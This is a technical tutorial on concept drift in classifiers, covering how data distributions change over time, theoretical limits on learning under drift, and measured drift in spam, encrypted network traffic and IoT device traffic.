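# Benign and adversarial change in data distributions over time

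## Stationary and changing data distributions

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an object based on its measured properties, called features. Suppose a spam filter checks each incoming e-mail for only three words, "free", "meeting" and "christmas", and records a 1 for each word that occurs and a 0 for each that does not. A message that contains "free" but neither of the others has the feature vector x = (1,0,0). Its label is L if the message is legitimate and M if it is spam. M stands for "malicious", the general name for the class that a security classifier has to keep out. Real filters differ mainly in scale. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) compares filters that used between 1,000 and 20,000 words.

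Three yes-or-no features give eight possible vectors, which two labels turn into sixteen combinations. The joint distribution p(X,Y) of features X and label Y assigns a probability to each combination, and the sixteen probabilities add up to 1. Anyone who knew these probabilities could build the best possible filter by comparing p(x,L) with p(x,M) for each vector x and choosing the label with the larger value, provided that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In practice nobody knows them, so the designer fits the classifier to a collection D of labelled messages.

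### The stationarity assumption

Fitting a filter to old messages makes sense only if new messages resemble them. Formally, this is the stationarity assumption that data arriving in operation follow the same distribution as the data collected during design.

Designers rely on the assumption again when they measure how good a classifier is. In k-fold cross-validation, a standard method, the designer cuts D at random into k parts, trains the classifier on k − 1 of them, counts its errors on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. The average of the k error rates is an estimate of

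error on D = the sum of p_D(x,y) over all pairs (x,y) for which f(x) ≠ y,

where f(x) is the label that the classifier assigns to x and p_D is the distribution behind D. The error in some later month is the same sum with that month's probabilities in place of p_D. If the distribution has stayed as it was, the two sums agree. If it has moved they may be far apart, and no amount of reshuffling will reveal the gap, because the training parts and the test parts all come from p_D.

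When D covers a long period, shuffling does further harm. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* examined an archive of spam from 2002 and found that words such as "nigeria", "lagos" and "assistance" became much more frequent in week 18, when many messages asked for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank. A random split puts some of those messages into the training set and others into the test set. The filter then scores well on this scheme, even though a filter built in week 17 would have been trained on few or no examples of it. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of bias in malware experiments, reports that cross-validation similarly inflates measured performance because programs in the same malware family resemble each other.

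The remedy is to split the data by date, as Biggio and colleagues did in their spam experiment, where they trained on the first 10,000 e-mails of a public corpus and tested on the next 10,000. Some widely used datasets lack the dates this requires. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) gives the example of DREBIN, a collection of Android malware whose publishers did not record when each program appeared. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises choosing a dataset for its time coverage first, because careful work later cannot make up for missing dates. A split by date can also leak information from the test period, for example when the alarm threshold is set on it. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against this because it tunes the detector to data that nobody would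 have had before deployment. Even a split without leakage measures only the change that happened to occur between the two periods in the archive.

### Two ways to take the joint distribution apart

To describe change, one adds a time index. Let p_t(X,Y), or p(X,Y;t), be the joint distribution at time t. Drift between two times t0 and t1 means that p_t0(x,y) ≠ p_t1(x,y) for at least one combination, which is the definition that Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use for what the literature calls concept drift. It covers every kind of change, so the next step is to ask which part of the distribution moved. The rules of probability allow two decompositions:

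p_t(X,Y) = p_t(Y) p_t(X|Y)

p_t(X,Y) = p_t(X) p_t(Y|X)

The first factorization follows the order in which messages are produced. A sender belongs to one class or the other, and then chooses the words. The class prior, p_t(Y), is the share of spam and of legitimate mail in the stream. It changes if spammers send more while everyone else writes as before. The class-conditional distribution, p_t(X|Y), is the frequency of each word pattern within one class. It changes if spammers start advertising a new product, or if an office starts to write "call" instead of "meeting".

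The second decomposition follows the order in which the filter works, from words to label. Here p_t(X) is the frequency of each word pattern in the whole stream, regardless of label, and p_t(Y|X) is the probability that a message with a given pattern is spam. If messages with "christmas" become three times as common in December among both spam and legitimate mail, p_t(X) changes, but the share of spam among messages with any given pattern stays the same. p_t(Y|X) can also change while p_t(X) stays the same. Fawcett counts as spam only unsolicited commercial mail from a sender unacquainted with the recipient, so when a recipient becomes a customer of a shop and asks for its offers, the shop's messages change from M to L even if their wording stays the same.

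### Real and virtual drift

These last two cases are called real drift, a change of p(Y|X), and virtual drift, a change of p(X) that leaves p(Y|X) unchanged. Usage is far from settled. Gama and colleagues list several rival meanings of "virtual", one of which includes changes that move the boundary between the classes. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for a change of p(Y|X), including "concept shift" and "population drift".

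The harder problem is that the two names suggest two causes. The table gives an example in which only the class prior changes. The size of the change comes from Fawcett, who reports a trial in which the daily share of spam in one person's mail ranged from 0.32 to 0.9 within a month. The other figures in the table are invented. They are for the vector x = (1,0,0), a message with "free" and neither of the other two words, and they assume that 10% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail has this pattern on both days.

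| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class prior p(M) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Share of spam with pattern x | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of legitimate mail with pattern x | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Spam with pattern x, per 1,000 messages | 32 | 90 |
| Legitimate mail with pattern x, per 1,000 messages | 34 | 5 |
| Share of all messages with pattern x, p(x) | 0.066 | 0.095 |
| Probability that a message with pattern x is spam | 0.48 | 0.95 |

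No sender has changed a word, and yet the last row, which is p(M|x), has nearly doubled. On day 1 the better guess for such a message is L, on day 2 it is M. The guess flips even if a blocked legitimate message costs ten times as much as a spam message let through, a ratio that Fawcett assumes in one calculation. Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows why:

p(M|x) / p(L|x) = [p(M) / p(L)] × [p(x|M) / p(x|L)]

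The second bracket is 2 on both days. The first rises from 0.47 to 9, so the odds of spam rise from slightly under 1 to 18. A change in the prior would leave p(Y|X) unchanged only if no pattern ever occurred in both classes.

So a change of prior is real drift by the definition, and it also changes p(X). Authors nonetheless disagree on how to classify it. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) classifies it as virtual drift, on the grounds that virtual drift does not change the class boundaries. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, list it among the sources of real drift, which matches the table. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, drops the distinction between real and virtual drift because p(Y|X) depends on p(X|Y) through Bayes' rule, so a change in one often changes the other.

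That goes a little too far, since the distinction does mark what an operator can observe. A change of p(X) is visible in the incoming messages. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that a change of p(Y|X) typically takes labels to detect, and they add that the categories overlap. An operator without labels would notice on day 2 that pattern x had become more common, but could not tell that the right answer for it had changed. "Real" and "virtual" describe how a change affects the two factors of the second decomposition, but finding the source of the change requires looking at the first.

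### Four patterns in time

Drift also differs in its course. The literature distinguishes four patterns, which a mathematical model of the time course can make precise.

Abrupt drift replaces one distribution with another at a single moment. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. In incremental drift, the distribution passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out and becomes less accurate. In gradual drift, the data come from both the old and the new distribution for a while, with a growing share from the new one and no intermediate states. This happens when a reader of property news switches from dwelling houses to holiday homes but keeps going back to the houses for some time. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as fashions do.

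The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Khan and Sadaoui list the slow degradation of machinery as gradual drift, although it is hard to see how it differs from the worn sensor. Žliobaitė doubts that the categories can be mutually exclusive, since the speed of a change depends on how long a stretch of data one looks at. She also excludes seasonal change with a known period, because a designer can plan for it, but includes a summer peak in ice-cream sales that starts at a different time each year. Single odd messages are noise rather than drift, though the first few examples of the new distribution in a gradual drift look much like noise.

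### Three applications and their errors

Biggio and colleagues studied three applications, which serve as the running examples from here on: spam filtering, biometric verification and network intrusion detection. In biometric verification, a person claims an identity and presents, for example, a fingerprint and a face. The system compares each with a stored template and uses the similarity scores as features. Network intrusion detection looks for malicious activity in network traffic. The detector that Biggio and colleagues studied represents each packet by the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in its content, and raises an alarm when a packet differs too much from a model of normal traffic.

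Each application has two kinds of error, under different names.

| Application | L | M | M taken for L | L taken for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Legitimate e-mail | Spam | False negative | False positive |
| Biometric verification | Genuine user | Impostor | False acceptance | False rejection |
| Intrusion detection | Normal traffic | Intrusion | False negative (missed intrusion) | False positive (false alarm) |

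The false acceptance rate is the fraction of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the fraction of genuine attempts that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. For an application with fairly high security needs, Biggio and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject one genuine user in ten in order to accept only one impostor in a thousand. In spam filtering the priorities are usually reversed, because losing a legitimate message tends to do more damage than letting an unwanted one into the inbox.

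Both rates are fractions within one class, so for a fixed classifier they depend on p_t(X|Y) and not on the class prior. The overall error does depend on it:

overall error = p_t(M) × (rate of M taken for L) + p_t(L) × (rate of L taken for M)

With the priors in the earlier table, a filter that lets through 10% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail misclassifies 3.9% of all messages on day 1 and 9.1% on day 2, even though neither rate has changed. If either rate changes by more than chance would explain, the features within the corresponding class have changed.

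People can cause such changes on purpose. An evasion attack manipulates the input to a trained classifier. For instance, a spammer might spell "free" as "fr.ee" so that the first feature becomes 0. A poisoning attack manipulates the data from which a classifier will learn. For instance, someone might send traffic to an intrusion detector during training so that a later intrusion will pass as normal. Biggio and colleagues use the older terms "exploratory" and "causative" for these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, uses "evasion" and "poisoning".

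An evasion attack of this sort lowers the frequency of "free" within spam, and so would a season in which spammers happened to sell something else. The three-word filter would record the same shift in p_t(X|M) in both cases, and neither decomposition has a term for the person or event that caused it. Does the cause matter, then?

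## Models of change over time

The cause of a drift is relevant to classification when it limits how the distribution can change. For example, a sensor wears out slowly, while a spammer can rewrite a template overnight. Quantifying such a limit requires a model of how p_t(X,Y) depends on t. Several such models are in use, and those with weaker assumptions generally need more data.

### Time as an index and time as a random variable

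In the notation p_t(X,Y), t is only an index. Each moment has its own distribution, with no assumed relation to the others, so the notation can represent any drift. However, someone has to estimate each distribution separately. For the three-word filter, that means estimating fifteen free probabilities at each moment, while a stream supplies one message at a time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that nobody can estimate a distribution from a single sample drawn from it. In practice, an analyst pools a day or a month of mail and treats the distribution as constant within that period, which is already an assumption about the speed of change.

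Hinder and colleagues treat the date T of a data point as random, with a distribution P_T over the observation period. A data point that arrives at T = t follows the distribution D_t. For a classifier, a data point is a message with its label, so D_t is the same as p_t(X,Y). Drift exists if there is a positive probability of observing two points that come from different distributions. A change does not count as drift if it lasts only for moments when no data can arrive.

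The gain is that data and date now have a single joint distribution. For any window of time W,

D_W = p(X,Y | T in W)

is the average of D_t over the window, weighted by how much data arrive at each moment, and every message from the window helps to estimate it. For a shuffled archive the window is the whole period, and the average may be a distribution that never held on any day. If "christmas" occurs in 30% of December messages and in none during the rest of the year, the shuffled archive has it in 2.5% of messages, a frequency that no month ever had.

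Averaging over a window also obscures changes within it. Under a weekly cycle, any two adjacent seven-day windows have the same average, so a detector that compares these averages will miss the drift. The model also assumes that messages are independent given their dates, which is false for a thousand copies of one advertisement. P_T describes only the archive, so drawing conclusions about next month requires a further assumption.

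### Moving mixtures and hidden regimes

One such assumption is that the stream draws on a few fixed sources and only their shares change. With two sources P and Q,

p_t = f(t) P + (1 − f(t)) Q, where f(t) lies between 0 and 1.

Hinder and colleagues build test streams in this way, and in 2007 Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva proposed a framework of this kind for simulating changing environments. Drift is abrupt if f steps from 1 to 0, gradual if f declines slowly, and recurring if f cycles. The model also covers a change in the class prior. If P is the distribution of spam and Q that of legitimate mail, then f(t) is p_t(M).

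The designer has to estimate the sources P and Q only once, and after that only the mixing weight f at each moment. However, a mixture can't produce anything that is absent from both sources, so a scam whose wording has probability zero under both P and Q has probability zero for every f. A mixture also can't represent intermediate states. Suppose P describes an accurate thermometer and Q one that reads two degrees too high. Mixing them gives a stream in which some readings are right and others are two degrees too high, whereas a thermometer halfway through its decline reads one degree too high every time. If the sources aren't known beforehand, they can't be determined uniquely from the data. A stream in which f runs between 0.2 and 0.8 is indistinguishable from one in which f runs between 0 and 1 and the two sources are less extreme.

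In a hidden-regime model, the stream follows one of K fixed distributions at a time and switches between them according to a rule, usually a table of probabilities for moving from each regime to each of the others. The designer must estimate the K distributions, the K(K − 1) switching probabilities and, continually, which regime is in force. This model suits recurring drift well. For example, "free" might occur in 10% of messages in ordinary weeks and in 40% during sales. If three of five new messages contain the word, the odds of a sale rise by a factor of (0.4/0.1)³ × (0.6/0.9)², or about 28. Five messages may therefore be enough to recognize a familiar regime, while learning an unfamiliar one could take thousands. When regimes recur, old data can be more useful than recent data. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) notes that in finance, data from an earlier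 crisis may resemble the current crisis more closely than data from just before it.

The model fails when the next regime is new. Its switching probabilities are also hard to learn from an archive that contains only three or four switches, and the true times of change in real streams are typically unknown. Benchmark designers therefore introduce changes themselves. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle a real stream to remove any existing drift, then inject a change at a random point, for instance by swapping class labels or permuting features. They know exactly when the injected drift began, but the shuffling also removes any seasonal patterns or trends in the original stream.

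### Parameters that move

To model incremental drift, one needs a distribution that can change shape. One writes p_t(X,Y) = p(X,Y;θ_t), where θ_t is a small set of parameters such as word frequencies, and then models how θ_t changes.

A linear trend, θ_t = a + bt, has only a and b to estimate and can predict values that never occur in the archive, including absurd ones. If 10% of spam contains "free" and that share rises by one percentage point a month, the predicted share passes 100% after seven and a half years. Applying the trend to the log-odds of the share keeps the prediction below 100%, but it still approaches 100% regardless of what spammers do next.

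A random walk, θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ε_t, adds an independent step ε_t with mean zero and standard deviation τ each time. The designer estimates τ and the current value. The best forecast is the current value, and the forecast's uncertainty grows with the square root of time. If τ is 0.1 percentage points a day, the standard deviation after 100 days is one percentage point. The model describes wear and slow changes in fashion reasonably well, but it handles jumps badly, because a τ small enough to filter out noise also makes the estimate slow to adjust after a jump.

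### The size and rate of a drift

Comparing drifts across these models takes a common measure of distance. Most of the theory uses the total variation distance,

d_TV(p,q) = ½ × the sum of |p(x,y) − q(x,y)| over all pairs (x,y),

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any one event. Take a filter with only the two words "free" and "meeting", and let the invented figures below be the joint distribution in January and in July.

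| Words in the message | Label | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | L | 0.25 | 0.29 | +0.04 |
| "free" only | L | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| "meeting" only | L | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Both | L | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Neither | M | 0.16 | 0.28 | +0.12 |
| "free" only | M | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| "meeting" only | M | 0.03 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| Both | M | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The absolute changes add up to 0.36, so the distance is 0.18. A mistake by the filter is also an event, so the error of a fixed filter can change by at most 0.18. The best rule in January is to block messages that contain "free" but not "meeting". Its error is 0.23 in January and 0.37 in July, a rise of 0.14. The same rule is still the best one in July, so the drift has made the problem harder and retraining would not help.

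The formula also applies to parts of the distribution. The distance is 0 between the two class priors, 0.16 between the two distributions of word patterns without labels, 0.28 within spam, and 0.08 within legitimate mail. An operator without labels would measure slightly less drift than there was, because spam gained some of the "meeting" messages that legitimate mail lost.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a drift's magnitude, the distance between its start and its end, from its path length, the sum of the distances over all the small steps in between. If the mail moves straight to its July state and straight back by the next January, the magnitude over the year is 0 and the path length is 0.36. Dividing path length by duration gives the average rate, here 0.03 a month. The theorems below use samples instead of months as the unit of time. At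 3,000 messages a month, an even drift of 0.18 over half a year is 0.00001 per message.

In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) criticize total variation for ignoring which classifiers are under consideration. They replace it with the discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss (here, the error rate) for any classifier in the chosen class. Suppose the class contains only filters that look at "free" and never at "meeting". The largest change in error for any of these filters between January and July is 0.14, which is smaller than 0.18, the largest difference over all events. The discrepancy never exceeds the largest difference over all events, and it can be far smaller.

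### How far back to train

A designer who knows the rate of drift can work out how much past data to use. Suppose the distribution moves by at most Δ in total variation per message, and the designer measures error rates on the last n messages. These measurements can be wrong for two reasons.

Chance produces an error of about c/√n, where the constant c grows with the variety of classifiers among which the designer chooses. Age produces another. A message that is k steps old comes from a distribution up to kΔ away from the present one, and the average of kΔ over the window is about nΔ/2. Together,

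E(n) = c/√n + nΔ/2.

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative −c/(2n^(3/2)) + Δ/2 to zero gives

best n = (c/Δ)^(2/3), with E = 1.5 × c^(2/3) × Δ^(1/3).

For c = 1 and Δ = 0.000001, the best window holds 10,000 messages and the error is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to 2,500 messages and the error doubles to 0.03. The next table also shows the error when the window is not the best size for the drift.

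| Drift per message | n = 2,500 | n = 10,000 | n = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 0.000008 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.165 |

Underestimating the drift increases the error more than overestimating it. If a designer prepares for slow drift and the drift is fast, the error is 0.05 instead of 0.03, while the opposite mistake raises it only from 0.015 to 0.021. For the two-word stream, which drifts by 0.00001 per message, the best window is about 2,150 messages, or three weeks of mail.

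A longer archive does not help beyond this point. As long as the distribution may keep moving at rate Δ, the error has a floor, and halving that floor requires Δ to be eight times smaller. If each message's true label arrives only after k more messages, the newest usable example is k steps old, and the error grows by up to kΔ.

The same U-shaped curve appears in simulations. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) estimates a moving slope in an artificial economy from windows of 40, 80 and 160 observations. The shortest window gives an erratic estimate, and the longest gives a smooth one that takes a long time to reach the true value, so 80 is the least bad of the three. A window with a sharp cutoff also makes the estimate jump whenever an influential observation drops out, because it gives full weight to the oldest observation inside it and none to the one just before.

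### What the theorems prove

The calculation above simplifies a line of results that began in the early 1990s. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, derived limits on the rate of change within which learning remains possible, including when the joint distribution of examples and labels changes. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, kept p(X) fixed and let only the correct labelling change, which is purely real drift.

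These theorems bound the excess error, the amount by which a classifier does worse than the best one in its class at that moment. The January filter in the example has an excess error of zero in July even though it misclassifies 37% of the mail. The bounds also replace the constant c with the VC dimension d, which measures how rich the class is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear filters over k words, it is k + 1.

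Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that a learner which minimizes its error on the last n examples has, with high probability, an excess error of at most

constant × √(d/n) + (n + 1)Δ,

where Δ now limits the discrepancy between consecutive distributions. The best n is proportional to (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the excess error is then of order (dΔ)^(1/3). This is the simple formula with c proportional to √d. The dependence on d is far from harmless. With c = √d and Δ = 0.000001, a linear filter over 1,000 words would need a window of about 100,000 messages, and the formula gives an error of 0.15. Such numbers are guarantees for the worst case, and a real filter may do much better.

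No learner can improve on the cube root in general. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) shows that a learner can keep its excess error to ε only if the drift is at most about ε³/d per step, and that a drift smaller than this by a logarithmic factor is enough.

Faster drift is tolerable if some classifier in the class labels everything correctly at each moment. A single mistake then counts as evidence against a classifier, where otherwise it might be bad luck. The statistical error falls roughly as d/n instead of √(d/n), and balancing d/n against nΔ gives an error of order √(dΔ). The tolerable drift is therefore of order ε²/d, and Helmbold and Long prove that no algorithm can tolerate more for linear classifiers, up to a constant. Barve and Long reach nearly the same rate when the labelling stays fixed and only p(X) moves. In these results, whether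 the labels are clean matters more than whether the drift is real or virtual. For an error of 1%, clean labels permit drift a hundred times as fast, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Real labels usually contain some errors. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the correct rule is a linear classifier, but each label may be wrong with a probability that depends on the message and never exceeds some η below one half. The paper shows that the rate √(dΔ) is still achievable with this noise, up to logarithmic factors, if computing time is unlimited. Its practical algorithm assumes that every message lies at least a margin γ from the boundary between the classes. The algorithm splits the stream into blocks, adjusts the classifier step by step on the first half of each block, and uses the second half to select the best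 of the resulting versions. It runs in polynomial time and reaches an error of η plus a term of order Δ^(1/3)/γ, again up to logarithmic factors.

The cube root therefore returns, this time because of limits on computation. Ma and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid it, even if every label has the same probability of being wrong. In their hard case, nearly all examples are useless because the correct label is always the same until shortly before the end. The correct label then changes for a slowly growing share of examples, in a direction not known beforehand, and the noise hides this change from a broad class of efficient tests. The evidence is strong but conditional, because it extends from this class to all efficient algorithms only under a conjecture.

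### When nobody knows the rate

A designer seldom knows Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) shows how to choose the window without it. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each stage, it compares the last n examples with the last 2n by measuring how much the error of any classifier in the class differs between the two sets. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and uses the last n examples.

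The algorithm finds the largest difference by flipping the labels of the newer n examples, leaving the older n as they are, and training a classifier on all of them. A classifier that does well on this altered set is right about the old data and wrong about the new, so its accuracy on the set measures how much has changed. This is an ordinary training problem, which is hard to solve exactly for many classes of classifier.

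The adaptive window's error bound is, up to a constant factor and a very slowly growing term, as good as the bound for the best window chosen with full knowledge of the drift. If the distribution has not changed, the algorithm uses essentially all the past data. It can also improve on the standard bound when the distribution keeps moving but past distributions stay close to the present one. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a stream in which two small groups of inputs alternate in having the wrong label. The distribution moves by about Δ at every step, so the path length grows without limit, but no past distribution is further than Δ from the present one. The standard bound is of order Δ^(1/3), which is 0.01 for Δ = 0.000001. Given enough data, the adaptive window's bound falls to order Δ, because it depends on how far past distributions are from the present one, not on the path length.

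Later work relaxes several restrictions. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, estimates a changing distribution over a set of values that need not be finite or known in advance, such as a vocabulary that keeps gaining words. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, do not use a window. They express the past sequence as a sum of wavelets, which are short up-and-down patterns of different lengths, shrink the small coefficients towards zero as probable noise, and take the latest value of what remains. With the simplest wavelets, this method matches the guarantee of Mazzetto and Upfal. Smoother wavelets can follow a trend, whereas a window would have to stay short because the level keeps changing. The evidence for this advantage is mostly experimental, because they cannot guarantee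 that wavelets in general do at least as well as the simplest kind.

Risk forecasters in finance have developed a similar procedure. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares each candidate window with shorter ones, sets the tolerance by resampling the data, and keeps the longest window that passes. But the exact choice of window may matter less than it seems. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* found in experiments on stock returns that several windows could perform about equally well, and its method is designed only to come close to the best fixed window in hindsight. The formula above predicts this, since E(n) is flat near its minimum. For Δ = 0.000001, doubling the window from 10,000 to 20,000 messages raises the error only from 0.015 to 0.017.

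### The limit on speed

None of these theorems depends on why the distribution changes. The upper bounds hold for every sequence of distributions that respects the limit, including the most harmful one. They therefore also limit the damage an opponent can do, provided he moves the distribution by at most Δ per message and chooses the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to the classifier.

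Without a limit on how much the distribution can change at each step, no useful guarantee can be proved. If a coin toss decides before each message whether the correct labelling is the old one or its exact opposite, past messages don't help predict the next label, and every classifier is wrong half the time. An attacker can exceed the limit with a much smaller change. Suppose one spammer sends a tenth of all mail and rewrites every message overnight, so that the new versions share no word pattern with the old. The distribution jumps by 0.1 in a single step, which is 100,000 times the Δ for which a window of 10,000 messages was the right size. After 5,000 more messages, half the window is still out of date, and the jump still contributes 0.05 to the drift term.

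An adaptive window would shrink sooner, but only after enough labelled messages had arrived to reveal the change. With a sampling error of 1/√n, a change of 0.1 starts to be detectable after about a hundred labelled messages, so a spammer who rewrites his messages more often than that can change them again before the window adapts. A thermometer wears slowly, which gives some reason to assume a small Δ, but there is no similar reason to assume one for an attacker.

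## Benign drift in e-mail, network traffic and biometrics

Any limit Δ on benign drift in e-mail, network traffic and biometrics must be based on measurements, because mail, traffic and faces do not wear out the way a thermometer does. Traffic and biometrics have long archives, some recorded with no attacker present. The evidence for e-mail is older and harder to interpret.

### Topics and words in e-mail

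Legitimate mail changes with the work and interests of the people who write it. Žliobaitė describes two levels of change in streams of mail and news: topics come and go, and the vocabulary within a topic changes too. One of her examples is an analysis of *Science* magazine from 1881 to 1999, which traced how scientific topics emerged, peaked and declined. For legitimate mail, one can write the two levels as

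p_t(X|L) = the sum of π_k(t) × p_t(X|L,k) over all topics k,

where π_k(t) is the share of topic k in legitimate mail at time t. If only the shares move, this is the moving mixture of the previous section. If the vocabulary moves, the sources of the mixture change as well.

A word count alone can't distinguish change at one of the two levels from change at the other. Suppose 20% of an office's legitimate mail is about appointments, and "meeting" occurs in 60% of those messages and in 10% of the rest. The word then occurs in 20% of legitimate mail. That figure falls to 15% if appointments shrink to 10% of the mail, or if they keep their share but writers switch to "call", so that only 35% of messages about appointments contain "meeting". Old messages about appointments remain good training examples in the first case, but in the second they train the filter on outdated wording.

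Fawcett separates perpetual spam topics, such as mortgage refinancing and money-making schemes, from topics that arrive in epidemics. Word frequencies fluctuate even within the perpetual topics. He expects some components of spam to stay constant or change slowly, so some parts of an old archive stay useful longer than others. Spam is poorly suited to measuring benign drift, however, because senders change their wording both to sell different things and to get past filters.

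Measuring the amount of drift is difficult too. Fawcett pointed out that researchers had not agreed on a measure, and he turned to a chi-squared test that Swan and Allan had used to find sudden bursts of topics in daily news. The test is used to judge whether a word's frequency in one period differs from its frequency at other times by more than chance would explain. With enough mail, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so a significant result does not mean the drift is large.

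The design of a test determines which part of the drift it can measure. *Adaptive Spam Detection Inspired by a Cross-Regulation Model of Immune Dynamics* (2008) used six sets of messages built around the mail of the energy company Enron. It trained each filter on the first 200 messages of a set and tested it on later windows of 200. Every window was half spam, which kept the class prior fixed, so any loss of accuracy must come from a change in p_t(X|Y). In a real mailbox, the prior changes too. The spam also came from separate collections, so the spam and legitimate mail were never in the same inbox. All this work is from before 2011 and gives little basis for choosing a Δ for legitimate mail today.

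### Encrypted network traffic

Network operators can record traffic automatically for months. The usual unit of analysis is the flow, the sequence of packets that belong to one connection. Since most flows are now encrypted, classifiers rely largely on the sizes, directions and timing of packets. *SEROA* (2026) lists changes on servers, differences between devices and changing user behaviour as reasons these features change. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026) adds new browsers, changes in how researchers collect and label the data, and what it calls protocol drift. This is a shift caused by the protocol itself, such as a new way of exchanging encryption keys, even when the users' software, the place of measurement and the labels stay the same.

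Most long-term measurements concern classifiers that identify the service or device behind a flow. Y then has more than two values, but the formulas are the same. These studies report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flows assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's flows that the classifier assigns to it). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all classes.

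*When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) trained a classifier on one week of traffic from January 2022 and applied it, unchanged, to the rest of the year. The traffic came from a Czech backbone network and used TLS, the web's standard encryption protocol. The task was to tell ten services apart using only the lengths and directions of packets.

| Weeks after training | Macro-F1 | Points lost per week since the previous row |
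|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | – |
| 16 | 87.4% | 0.50 |
| 33 | 79.9% | 0.44 |
| 47 | 75.2% | 0.34 |

Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 75.6%, an increase in error of 0.198. The study sampled 500 flows per service, which removes most of the effect of the class prior, so the drop reflects a change in p_t(X|Y). The error of a fixed classifier can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The distribution of the sampled flows must therefore have moved by at least about 0.2 in total variation over the year, apart from sampling error.

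The same classifier deteriorated much faster on QUIC, a newer protocol that combines transport and encryption. Its macro-F1 fell from 85.3% to 75.1% in three weeks, or 3.4 points a week, whereas it had not fallen at all over the first three weeks of the TLS archive. The QUIC archive covers four weeks and 153 million flows, and *Universal Embedding Function for Traffic Classification via QUIC Domain Recognition Pretraining* (2025) also reports marked drift in the archive's first two weeks. That study had a different purpose and was designed to avoid the drift. This is reasonable for a single experiment, but if many studies do the same, the literature will make classifiers look more durable than they are.

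Changing a single protocol setting can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than a year of ordinary change. *When Handshakes Go Dark* also reports on a version of its classifier trained on visits to 41 websites that used one encryption method, AES-128-GCM. Its accuracy was 98.6% on further AES-128-GCM traffic but 64.2% on connections that used AES-256-GCM. An operator would see this sort of abrupt drift if a popular browser suddenly changed its preferred encryption method.

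The measuring equipment can cause drift as well. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025) used the same year of TLS traffic but with well over a hundred services. A classifier trained on the first week and never updated had a mean F1 of 0.546 over the year. Much of the decline came in March, when a change in the monitoring infrastructure affected most of the services at once. Later drifts recurred every few months and appeared mainly in the sizes of the first and fourth packets of a flow. Soukup and colleagues attribute these drifts to servers regularly changing the certificates they send when a connection opens.

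In the two studies of the TLS archive, one classifier was still at 75% after 47 weeks, while the other averaged 55%. The studies differ in the number of services, the features and the learning method, so no single rate of decay applies to every classifier on the archive. Drift also varied across services, and Soukup and colleagues detected none in roughly half of them.

### Devices in a laboratory

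Backbone traffic may include unnoticed attacks, so traffic from a controlled laboratory comes closer to showing purely benign drift. Azizi, Okui and colleagues recorded laboratory traffic from 21 types of connected device, such as smart speakers, cameras and plugs, for more than two years (*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, 2026). They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on flows from the last three months of 2021. Its macro-F1 was initially 0.974. Without updates, the score began to fall in the middle of 2022, then partly recovered in the second half of 2023.

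Recall stayed high for six device types, declined for eleven, and fell and then recovered for four. One of those four was a smart-home hub. After its recall recovered, its flows differed from the training data but had moved to a region that the old classifier assigned to the right device, so the recovery was not due to recurring drift. The flows of a lighting hub covered only part of their original range in the first week of 2022, and the classifier still recognized nearly all of them. A detector that measures only the distance between distributions would raise an unnecessary alarm for the lighting hub.

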